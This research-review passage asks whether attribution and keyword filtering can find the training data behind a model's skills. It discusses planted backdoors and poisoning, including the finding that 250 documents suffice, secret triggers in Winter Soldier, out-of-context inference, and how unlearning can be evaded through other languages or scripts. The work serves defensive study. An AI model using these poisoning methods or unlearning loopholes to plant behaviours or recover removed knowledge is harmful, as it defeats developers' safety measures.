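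## Can attribution find training examples that were planted on purpose?

Nobody knows which documents in an ordinary corpus taught a model a skill, or what share of them a search has found. Researchers can instead plant altered examples in the training data, check that the model has learned the intended behaviour, and test whether an attribution method finds the planted examples. Since they have the full list of those examples, they can measure recall directly.

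Many of these experiments use backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or, for an image classifier, a pair of glasses. Only the altered training examples link the trigger to the bad behaviour. An investigator starts with one case of that behaviour and tries to trace it back to those examples.

### Clustering and pruning

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system for tracing planted training examples in image and malware classifiers. A single planted example usually has too little effect to measure, so the system tests groups of examples.

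For each training example, the system computes the gradient that would push the model towards assigning equal probability to every class. It uses these gradients to sort the examples into two clusters. It then applies an unlearning method to one cluster and runs the misclassified input through the model again. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the system discards that cluster as harmless. It splits the remaining data and repeats the process until it can't discard any more, then identifies the remaining examples as planted.

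Planted examples can give a very clear signal. In one test on small photographs, the loss on the wrong answer started at 0.09, so the model was confident in it. Unlearning a harmless cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, while unlearning a cluster of planted examples raised it to 6.91. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision was at least 98.4 per cent and recall at least 96.8 per cent. When Shan and colleagues tried an influence function on the small photographs, it scored below 69 per cent on both measures. On a larger image collection, the influence function hadn't finished after 15 days.

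Recall was slightly lower, at 97.1 per cent, when the trigger was a pair of glasses. When Shan and colleagues removed the planted photographs that the system had missed and ran the attack again, its success rate fell by only 0.08 per cent, compared with 1.02 per cent when they removed the same number of planted photographs at random. The missed photographs therefore contributed very little to the attack, so a recall figure that counts every planted example equally can make a search look worse than it was.

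The method would be hard to apply to a dangerous skill, because pruning works only if most of the data is irrelevant to the behaviour. Unlearning a cluster of ordinary biology papers would probably make a model slightly worse at a laboratory procedure. The system would then keep the cluster, and the search could stop narrowing before it had ruled out most of the corpus.

### Backdoors in language models

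Influence methods have done badly at finding backdoor examples in language models' training data. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 instructions, 250 of which had a trigger and an altered response. The trigger then worked on more than 99 per cent of test prompts. The researchers ranked the training examples with six existing gradient-based methods and checked what share of the top 250 were planted. The share was between 4 and 8 per cent for the six methods, compared with an expected 5 per cent for a random ranking.

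The researchers' own method, RepT, scored over 99 per cent. It compares the model's internal activity on different examples instead of the gradients of its parameters. For each example, it records the activity at the end of the prompt and the direction in which that activity would have to change for the model to begin the response. A training example ranks highly if its activity and direction are both similar to those for the bad response.

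But every planted instruction began with the same trigger. Anyone who had seen the trigger could have found all 250 with a plain text search, and the experiment didn't include one. RepT may have detected the trigger regardless of how much the examples influenced the model.

The existing methods did better at tracing false facts. In the same study, 100 of 1,000 training examples contained an error, such as the wrong chemical symbol for silver. The existing methods' top 100 lists included 11 to 53 per cent of these examples, compared with 10 per cent for a random list and 88 to 98 per cent for RepT. A method that fails on backdoors may therefore do less badly on false facts.

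In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), planted examples made up 1 per cent of a classifier's training set. Influence methods did poorly at finding them, while the paper's new measure found nearly all. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) adapts tracing to models that write code. Given a report of a malicious completion, the method searches for the training files responsible.

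### 250 documents

Planted examples made up between 1 and 10 per cent of the data in most of these tests, but a model can learn a behaviour from a far smaller share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They saw no successful attack with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

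For a forget set, the number of documents a search misses can therefore matter more than the percentage. O'Brien and colleagues measured a recall of about 98 per cent for their blocklist of biology terms. At that rate, a corpus with 12,500 relevant documents would still have about 250 of them after filtering.

A model would not necessarily learn a dangerous skill from 250 missed documents. The planted documents all taught one very simple behaviour, producing gibberish. O'Brien and colleagues' filter also lowered one test score to chance despite any documents it missed. A model might need fewer than 250 documents to learn a single rare fact and many more to learn a long procedure. Later training also matters. In another of Souly and colleagues' experiments, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

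Tracing 250 documents in a corpus of this size would also be much harder than tracing 250 examples among 5,000. If the clean documents were about as long as the planted ones, the largest corpus had about 155 million documents. Suppose a method finds every planted document but wrongly flags one clean document in 10,000. It would flag about 15,500 clean documents along with the 250 planted ones, so only 1.6 per cent of the flagged documents would be planted. Among the 4,750 clean instructions in the fine-tuning experiment, the same error rate would produce less than one false alarm on average.

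### Invented and altered facts

Models learn planted facts much as they learn real ones, so planted facts are a more natural test of attribution than backdoors. They also let researchers compare attribution with plain text search.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) altered facts in the training text, for example by replacing Microsoft with Google, and tried to find the documents behind a model's false answers. The replacements reduce the word overlap that text search relies on. The table shows the percentage of the relevant documents that each approach ranked in its top 50.

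| Model | BM25 text search | Similarity of internal activity | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 30.5 | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 23.6 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 31.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 |

Attribution clearly beat BM25, but on the largest model it did no better than comparing the model's internal activity. On that model, the best gradient method nearly always ranked a relevant document first, but its top 50 results left out 37 per cent of the relevant documents. One good source may be enough to explain an answer, but a forget set has to include all the relevant documents.

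Jiao and colleagues also hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, then added safe lookalikes, such as polite refusals of toxic requests. They scored each method by the area under its precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On the largest model, the lookalikes lowered the score of the gradient method LESS from 0.627 to 0.372 and the score of the activity comparison from 0.989 to 0.585. The score of WildGuard, a safety classifier that classifies the text itself, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. A search for hazardous biology would face a similar problem, because biosafety papers share much of their vocabulary and style with the papers a developer wants to remove.

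*DataDignity* also used lookalikes. For each invented article, Li and colleagues made an "anti-document" that kept the subject, the names and much of the wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the test questions. They trained nine models further on the whole collection and compared eleven kinds of text search. On average, the best search for each model and style of question put a valid source in its top ten for 37.3 per cent of answers. A scoring model that the researchers trained on answers with known sources did so for 52.2 per cent. For plainly worded questions the figures were 55.7 and 77.2 per cent, but for indirect ones they were 12.0 and 17.7 per cent.

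A method could score perfectly on this test without finding every source, because one valid version of the article in the top ten counts as a success. The scoring model also needs answers whose sources are already known, which an investigator doesn't have for a real capability.

The benchmarks give conflicting results for text search, and Yu and colleagues' experiments with invented facts help explain why. BM25, a text search method, did well throughout these experiments because each made-up function had a unique name that appeared in both the question and the right documents. Jiao and colleagues' replacements weaken that kind of clue.

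Yu and colleagues varied one property of the data at a time. As the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, recall with EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 per cent, a gentler decline than TRAK's. Adding distracting documents that copied the form of the test question but concerned a different function reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero, even with one document per fact. The researchers also taught the model invented rules for sorting objects, which it had to apply to new cases. Applying such rules is closer to a skill than recalling a fixed value is. No gradient method found more than 32 per cent of the documents responsible for this ability until the researchers changed how they computed the scores.

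### How far the comparison holds

A method that could trace a laboratory skill to its sources should be able to find 250 very similar examples in a set of 5,000. If it can't, that is strong evidence against using it to build a forget set. Success is much weaker evidence in its favour, because planted examples are unusually easy to find. They resemble one another and all teach one narrow behaviour that the rest of the corpus doesn't teach. A laboratory skill may depend on very many documents, most of which also teach other things.

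Some failures, however, have a cause that can be fixed, such as the loss, which Yu and colleagues replaced with the log-odds. Their other change, keeping only the highest-scoring tokens, is harder to apply. The best number to keep varied between tasks, and an investigator who doesn't already know which examples are responsible has no direct way to choose it.

A method may also fail a test because it accurately estimates a different kind of influence from the one the test measures. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used an image classifier simple enough for them to calculate effects precisely. They ranked training examples by how much one extra training step on each would change the loss on a query. This ranking had almost no correlation with the one they got by giving each example slightly more weight and letting the model settle at its new optimum,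 though both were correct.

Planted data is a harder test of attribution when it doesn't resemble the behaviour it causes. Training a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, a case of the emergent misalignment described earlier. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of harmful answers from two models trained this way with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure pieces of code. In a randomly chosen pair of one insecure and one secure piece, the insecure piece had the higher similarity to the harmful answers 60.4 per cent of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5 per cent for a Mistral model, where chance is 50 per cent.

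These figures are well below what a forget set requires. If the scores for each kind of code followed bell curves of equal width, the top 6,000 pieces would include about 57 per cent of the insecure code with Qwen and 78 per cent with Mistral, compared with half for a random 6,000. Still, the gradients picked up a connection that a search for harmful advice would have missed, because the code contains no such advice.

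Planted text can teach a model a behaviour without containing that behaviour in any form. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models to give secret responses to secret prompts by altering less than 0.005 per cent of the training tokens. Neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the corpus, so a text search for them would have found nothing to delete.

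## Can a model infer a hazardous conclusion that no document states?

An attacker designed the altered text in *Winter Soldier*, but a model can also learn something from ordinary documents that none of them states. Suppose a developer deletes every document that says where Paris is. The remaining flight times, weather records and travellers' letters may together be enough for a model to work out its location. If so, unlearning a forget set of only explicit statements won't remove the knowledge.

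Researchers call this ability out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning doesn't appear in the context window (the prompt and whatever the model has written so far). A model that combines ten documents in its prompt is reasoning in context, and so is one that writes out its steps. Evans's example of out-of-context reasoning is a model that must immediately name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model has to work out that the year was 1989 and the winner was Camilo José Cela without writing down the year. A model may also do some of the reasoning during training, as it finds a compact way to represent many scattered observations. Reasoning during training matters more for a forget set because it can happen without anyone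 asking the right question.

### The unnamed city

Evans credits Berglund and colleagues with the first definition of out-of-context reasoning, in 2023. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, and the models could then behave as described. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could also infer a fact that none of its training examples stated. The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on questions about their positions. Each training example gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and another city. The 500 known cities used for each comparison were at least 2,000 km away, so that nearby cities wouldn't reveal the answer. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and worded each question in five ways,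 which produced 5,045 examples per city, or 25,225 in total. No example stated which city a code stood for, although each began with instructions stating that the codes stood for real cities.

When the researchers then asked what city a code stood for, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56 per cent of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuned models. The prompt contained no distances, and the model wrote out no reasoning. A model might often answer "Paris" regardless of the code, so the researchers also measured how often it gave each name for a randomly chosen code. For a model that always names one of the five cities, this baseline is 20 per cent. GPT-3.5 could also use what it had inferred. Given one dish from the right country and four from neighbouring countries, it assigned the correct dish an average probability of 57 per cent.

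Without fine-tuning, models given up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt did no better than the baseline. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably inferred the cities during training, rather than recalling the distances and reasoning over them when asked.

The other four tasks involved coins, arithmetic functions, mixtures of two functions, and hidden values of 0 or 1. In the coin task, each example was a single flip. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The probabilities the models gave were enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both, including the cities task.

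When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city, so the researchers chose famous cities. It also struggled with more complex functions. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that 2024 models were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

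### Later experiments

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied how Gemma 3 12B makes these inferences. Fine-tuning one layer mostly added a single fixed direction to the model's internal activity, and training such a direction by itself also produced the inference. They suggest that the model already has an internal representation of the city, and that training steers the code name towards it. This explanation is tentative, because the learned direction was not very similar to the difference between the model's activity on the code name and on the real name. When they fine-tuned every layer instead of one, the model almost never made the inference for cities or functions.

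Models can struggle to combine even two facts without written reasoning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models invented facts in separate documents, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. The models knew each fact, but they did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born. They did well when they could write out the steps. They could also answer immediately if both facts had appeared in one training document, or if one was a real fact from pretraining.

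Newer models are much better at combining real facts. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7 per cent of two-step questions and 3.9 per cent of three-step questions. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 and 34 per cent, with the help of meaningless filler text. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. These questions specify which facts to combine, whereas a model that infers a city from distances has to find the pattern itself.

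In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested abduction, or inference to the best explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any sample replies. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model sample replies and asked for its name. It could identify Pangolin but struggled with the others, and Axolotl's replies made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". This is a weaker test than the city task, because the clues were in the prompt and only the descriptions came from training. In a second experiment, they also trained on sample replies, and a model that had already learned the descriptions picked up Axolotl's habit more strongly.

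No published study appears to have repeated the city experiment with pretraining in place of fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from three studies of grammar reviewed in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a corpus, and models trained on the rest still learned the construction from related constructions. Patil and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a range of grammatical rules. But when Oba and colleagues gave models only indirect evidence of how invented words behave, the models failed to generalise. All three used small corpora, of around 100 million words or fewer.

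### From the city to a hazardous fact

A model can learn a hazardous fact from a corpus that never states it if harmless documents in the corpus contain evidence for the fact and the model can combine that evidence. In that case, deleting explicit statements of the fact isn't enough to keep the model from learning it.

The city experiment was designed to include enough evidence to infer the city's position, but a real corpus may not contain enough to infer a given fact. A city's position is easy to recover because many other facts depend on it. Three exact distances usually fix a point on the globe, and the model had 500 rough ones. But the year a particular Paris café opened may affect nothing else in the corpus, in which case a model can't infer it once the developer deletes its only source. Similarly, a laboratory result that follows from known laws is easier to infer than one that researchers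 found by trial and error.

When O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on data screened with their strong filter, its score on one test fell to chance, so it apparently inferred little of the missing biology from the remaining documents. Larger models might infer more.

The evidence that models can combine clues comes from favourable conditions, with simple unknowns. Picking one of about 1,000 well-known cities takes ten yes-or-no decisions, while picking one of the 10²⁰ versions of a procedure with 20 steps and ten options at each step takes about 66. Errors also accumulate, so a model that inferred each of ten steps correctly 56 per cent of the time, independently, would get all ten right only 0.3 per cent of the time.

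The clues were also highly concentrated, whereas 5,045 examples would make up only about 0.0012 per cent of a corpus of 410 million documents. Dilution alone may not prevent learning, since Souly and colleagues' 250 planted documents worked at an even smaller share. But those documents shared a trigger, and the city examples shared a code name. Clues in ordinary text have no such label. The mixture task was the only one of the five without labels, and GPT-3.5 did poorly on it, though better than the baseline.

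The model also already knew of Paris, so it only had to connect a code name to it. A model that had never read about a hazardous technique would have nothing to connect the clues to and might settle on a more familiar answer, as this model did with Istanbul. However, GPT-3.5 correctly inferred functions such as x + 883, which are probably rare in its training data, so a simple unknown doesn't have to be familiar. Some inferences would also be wrong. *Generalization or Hallucination?* attributes both correct and false inferences in five models to the same mechanism, which links concepts whether or not one causes the other.

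The argument is therefore convincing for simple facts that leave many traces in other documents, but no experiment has shown that it holds for a long procedure. Where it holds, a developer could add the clues to the forget set. In the city example, the developer would have to delete distances, then flight times, then weather records, all of which are harmless and useful.

### Working it out from general science

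When a user asks for a conclusion, a model can also deduce it from principles it learned for other purposes. Suppose that no document gives the distance from Paris to Santiago. A model that has learned both cities' coordinates and the formula for distances on a sphere can calculate it. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the coordinates of a major city or the geometry. If a hazardous conclusion follows from general science in the same way, a forget set would have to include that science to prevent a capable model from reaching the conclusion.

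In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this route with harmless algorithms. They made three models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, then gave them programming problems that required the missing algorithm. The models could run code and got feedback on failed attempts. Two models that reason at length before answering succeeded in 30.1 and 35.2 per cent of attempts, while a third, which doesn't, succeeded in 6.6 per cent. All three usually rediscovered Kadane's algorithm, a short method for finding the run of numbers with the largest sum. No model rediscovered nine of the others, including Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. Step-by-step hints raised the success rates to between 46.6 and 73.2 per cent.

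Unlearning can leave knowledge behind, so some of these successes may have been recall, and Zhao and colleagues treat the rates as an approximate upper bound. But the bound applies only to the models they tested, which had 4 to 12 billion parameters. Programs are also unusually easy to check, since a model can test one in seconds, while someone in a laboratory may wait days to learn that a step has failed.

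Some researchers want unlearning to block such deductions. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* describes "deep unlearning", which requires that a model can't infer the target fact from the knowledge it retains. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, found that success depends on the form of the question. One method cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 63.5 per cent on questions that require chaining facts together, but by only 27.6 per cent on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. The model may still have answered some of these questions by recalling the hidden fact, so the result doesn't show that it inferred the fact from others.

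*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025), a proposal without experiments, defines the "forget-closure" of a scientific result, which includes every statement and paraphrase of the result, along with the intermediate results and chains of reasoning that lead to it. But a theorem follows from axioms, so a closure that contained every chain in full would contain the axioms too. Yang therefore proposes leaving a chosen set of axioms in place and testing whether the model can derive the theorem again. A successful derivation, which Yang would treat as evidence of scientific ability, would be a failure for a safety team. Removing more of the axioms would also remove more of the science.

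### What attribution would return

For the unnamed city, f could be the log-probability of "Paris" when someone asks what City 50337 is. The true influence of any one distance would be close to zero, because the others would remain. If a statistician fitted a position to 500 such distances, from cities spread evenly in all directions, dropping one would move the estimate by about a kilometre at most, although dropping all of them would leave nothing to fit. A text search for "Paris" wouldn't find these examples. A search for the code name would find them, but clues in ordinary documents don't have a code name.

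Attribution may still detect indirect evidence in groups of documents. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a study of 15 grammatical rules by Dai and colleagues. For each rule, the study looked at sentences that a filter for direct examples had missed. Removing the most influential of these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences. But Sindlinger and colleagues also note that no filtered set of documents fully isolates a property that a model acquires by combining examples.

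An answer that depends on two facts is easier to trace. Documents about Russ's marriage and documents about Hay's birthplace should both rank highly, and deleting either group would prevent the model from deriving the answer. If the model writes out its steps, however, the investigator has to be careful about what to score:

log p(steps, answer | question) = log p(steps | question) + log p(answer | question, steps)

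Once the steps include the fact that Hay was born in Showing, the answer is almost certain, so the last term is close to zero. An investigator who scored only this term would tend to find text that taught the model to repeat what it had just written. Scoring the steps too, as Ruis and colleagues did, also finds the documents that supplied the facts.

If a model calculates a distance from coordinates, the top-ranked documents would probably be geometry lessons and worked examples, like the explanations that ranked highly for slope questions. Even a perfectly accurate ranking could be useless as a forget set, because the same documents teach every harmless calculation of the same kind.

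## Which sources does a search of English text overlook?

An English keyword filter can miss a document that describes a dangerous procedure in full because the document is in Russian, or is a computer script or a filmed demonstration.

A search of English text overlooks documents in other languages, which may also have taught the model the skill. If some of the responsible documents are in Hindi, a model retrained from scratch without the English ones can learn the skill again from the Hindi ones. A separate problem is that a model may fail in English but still answer in Hindi after unlearning with an English forget set, even if every responsible document is in English. In that case, retraining without those documents removes the skill in all languages.

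### From one language to another

Models represent meaning partly in a form that different languages share. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on English plus French, German or Spanish. For 3,000 sentences and their translations, they checked whether a model's internal activity on each sentence was closer to its activity on the translation than on any other sentence. About halfway through the network, this was true of 93.7 per cent of sentences. The figure was almost as high, at 92.5 per cent, for models trained without any documents that mixed languages. A question in French can therefore produce much the same activity as the same question in English, which may be enough for the model to recall a fact it learned in English.

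But individual facts transfer poorly. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on English and Arabic, and inserted documents about invented facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They varied how many documents about each fact appeared in each language, then fitted

accuracy in English = α + β_E N_E + β_A N_A

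where N_E and N_A count the English and Arabic documents about a fact. The ratio β_A/β_E gives the value of one Arabic document as a share of the value of one English document. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9 per cent for a 360-million-parameter model and 5.9 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one. At the larger size, about 17 documents in one language helped as much as a single document in the other.

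Gaber and colleagues attribute much of this barrier to English and Arabic sharing few tokens. When they trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the numbers assigned to the tokens, no facts transferred between the copies. Replacing each Arabic word with an English counterpart, while keeping the Arabic grammar and word order, raised the small model's ratio to 12.6 per cent. Scientific text might transfer better than ordinary text, because formulas and gene names look the same in many languages, but sharing only some tokens between Arabic and English did little to improve transfer in these experiments.

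Searching only English text is risky even when a model transfers knowledge poorly between languages. Someone can ask in Arabic for what the model learned from Arabic documents, then translate the answer.

### Forgetting in one language

In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested how far forgetting spreads across 174 language-script pairs (each a language written in a particular script). They fine-tuned Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on facts about invented people. Each model learned the facts in one of 27 languages, and the researchers then applied one of three unlearning methods in the same language.

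They compared the probability of the right answer in the fine-tuned model (p_FT), the unlearned model (p_U) and a reference model that had never seen the facts (p_O). The share of access left is

R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O)

If the three probabilities are 0.40, 0.31 and 0.05, R is 0.26 divided by 0.35, so 74 per cent of the access remains. In the table, the question and answer are both in the language under test.

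| Method | Removed in the training language (per cent) | Removed in other languages, average | Other languages with at least 90 per cent removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100.2 | 63.5 | 18.0 | 75.4 |
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| GradDiff | 99.7 | 110.5 | 71.1 | 26.2 |

A figure above 100 means the unlearned model gave the right answer a lower probability than the reference model did. GradDiff's average of 110.5 combines languages in which it removed too much with others in which it removed too little. The weak points included widely spoken languages. With RMU, Russian was the language with the most access left in 27 of 70 models.

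Changing the script of a question was enough to recover one unlearned fact. The researchers had a model unlearn the facts using Hindi questions in Roman letters, with the answers in the usual Devanagari script. One question asked which genre an invented author, Kalkidan Abera, mainly writes in. When the question was in Roman letters, unlearning reduced the probability of the right answer from 0.538 to less than 0.001. When the same question was in Devanagari, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

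These forget sets were complete because fine-tuning had taught each model the facts in only one language. Retraining without that data would have removed the facts in every language, so they remained accessible because the unlearning methods failed. Their remaining accessible is not evidence of where a model's knowledge came from.

Skow and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same facts in six languages, so a forget set in English alone was incomplete. After unlearning in English alone, the models still gave the full answer 55.3 per cent of the time. Unlearning in the best combination of three languages lowered this to 19.6 per cent, and using all six lowered it to 13.7 per cent. But the share of answers that were gibberish rose from 3.1 per cent with English alone to 16.9 per cent with all six.

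### Learning from stray text

Researchers first noticed the effect of stray foreign text in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* reports that the model scored 11.5 BLEU when translating from French and 5 when translating into it, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches human ones. These are poor scores, but the developers had expected no French at all because they had removed non-English web pages from the training data. A language detector then found about 10 megabytes of French in the corpus, about 500 times less than researchers typically used to train a translation system without translated examples.

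Some of that French was inside English documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of an English speaker who breaks off to say "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". A filter that sorts whole pages by language would keep that page.

Other corpora had the same problem. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) estimates that six supposedly English corpora each held between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. One of them, C4, had already been filtered with a language classifier. RoBERTa models tended to identify parts of speech better in languages they had been trained on more, but the researchers didn't retrain any models to check whether the stray text was the cause.

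Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) ran removal tests in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*. They found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They then trained smaller models with and without the passages that contained such pairs, replacing the removed passages with other bilingual text. For translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, removing the passages lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU, but lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score only from 24.0 to 22.2. The larger model could learn to translate from weaker evidence, so a forget set of translated sentences would have removed very little of its skill, even though it would have removed most of the smaller model's.

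In Shao and colleagues' more recent experiment, documents that mixed languages made up about 2 per cent of the corpus. Removing them all lowered the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Putting back only the documents with parallel translations, about 14 per cent of the mixed ones, raised it to 20.2. Documents that switched between languages without translating were five times as common, but putting those back instead raised the score only to 12.4. Other abilities, such as common-sense reasoning in each language, hardly changed.

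Translation is a skill rather than a fact, so this result is relevant to dangerous skills. The documents responsible for the translation ability made up roughly 0.3 per cent of the corpus and included bilingual Airbnb listings and doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages. A search for texts about translation would have missed most of the responsible documents.

### Facts learned in Persian

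The clearest removal test for facts is in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, by Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026). They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English, continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, and tested it in Persian on 500 facts, with five plausible options per question. They then repeated the training with parts of the Persian text removed.

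| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0 |
| Complete | 46.6 |
| Without random sentences unrelated to the facts | 47.2 |
| Without sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 40.0 |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4 |

Persian training added 20.6 points, and deleting every mention of the subjects eliminated 14.2 of them. Most of the gain therefore came from Persian documents about the subjects, though the model already knew many of the same facts in English. One alternative explanation is that the model no longer recognised the subjects' Persian names. To test it, the researchers replaced the deleted sentences with neutral ones that kept the names, but accuracy fell further, to 28.0 per cent. (The repetitive replacements may have done some harm of their own.)

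Deleting only the sentences that named both the subject and the answer removed less than a third of the gain. Oji and colleagues suspect the model learned the rest from documents that mention the subject in one sentence and the answer in another. A keyword filter that looks for both terms in the same sentence would miss those documents in any language.

The model rarely transferred facts from English to Persian if their subjects were rare in the English text. When a subject appeared fewer than 1,000 times in that text, the model did little better in Persian than one with no Persian training. Similarly, if researchers described a dangerous technique mainly in Persian, the Persian documents would be the main source, and an English search would find only the few documents that discuss it in English. However, the model was small, the study covered one pair of languages, and none of the facts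 were hazardous.

### Searching in other languages

Translating a blocklist is difficult because a single term can take many forms in another language. For one fact about Einstein and physics, Oji and colleagues had to search for two Persian forms of "Einstein" and five of "physics". People who write Hindi in Roman letters often spell the same word differently. At five forms per term, covering ten more languages would add more than 300,000 entries to O'Brien and colleagues' list of 6,178 biology terms. Latin species names would match in many languages without translation, but everyday words for equipment and techniques would not.

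A multilingual classifier could avoid the need for a list, but the developer would need labelled examples to check its recall in each language. Attribution might help the developer decide which languages to check first. *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks* (2023) describes a way to measure how much one language's data influences answers in another, by counting its share of the most influential training examples. If Russian had a high share for a hazardous skill, the developer would have a reason to search the Russian documents more carefully, although the share depends on influence scores, which are often unreliable.

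### Code

Source code made up 5 per cent of PaLM's 780 billion training tokens, or about 39 billion, according to Briakou and colleagues. Some code contains procedures. For example, a script for a laboratory robot may list volumes, temperatures and waiting times in the right order, under variable names such as "vol_b" and "t2", and it might contain none of the terms on O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist. A notebook, which combines code, notes and results in one file, may name the technique once and give the rest only as code. A data file may contain only column headings and numbers.

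Classifiers can miss code for different reasons. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on papers and web pages, so it may be less accurate on scripts. A program's length can also make dangerous text harder to detect. If a 2,000-token program has a 40-token comment that explains a dangerous step, 98 per cent of what the classifier reads is something else.

Rathi and Radford's solution is to classify each token. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they tried to remove medicine from a model's training data while keeping biology. To predict medical text as well as their largest filtered models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of the compute if whole documents had been filtered out, and less than 1/7,000 if individual tokens had been replaced. But they trained on educational web pages and tested on articles and medical questions, so the result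 doesn't show that the method would find a procedure in a script.

For cyberattacks, the dangerous material is often the code itself. Li and colleagues searched GitHub for phrases they had chosen, so they could find only projects whose text used those phrases. A working attack tool with no documentation would not have matched, though a model could still learn from it.

### Images, audio and video

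A model trained only on text can learn from a scanned page if software has converted the page to text, but conversion errors can hide a keyword from an exact search. If the software has an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading each character, it gets all 34 characters of "infectious laryngotracheitis virus" right only 71 per cent of the time. A long document that repeats the term will probably contain at least one correct copy, but a single page may not. Conversion damages diagrams more, because it may keep the labels but lose the arrows that show how the parts fit together.

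Lecture transcripts have similar errors. Speech recognition tends to fail on rare technical names, which are the words a blocklist relies on, and a lecturer may point at a slide and say "this one" instead of naming anything. O'Brien and colleagues trained a classifier on papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures. This may help the classifier recognise transcripts, but the rewritten lectures lack the errors of real speech.

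Some models train directly on images, sound or video. A text search of this material covers only titles, captions and transcripts, where they exist. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what a successful reaction looks like, which people seldom write down. A developer could have another model describe every video and search the descriptions, but the search would miss whatever the descriptions left out.

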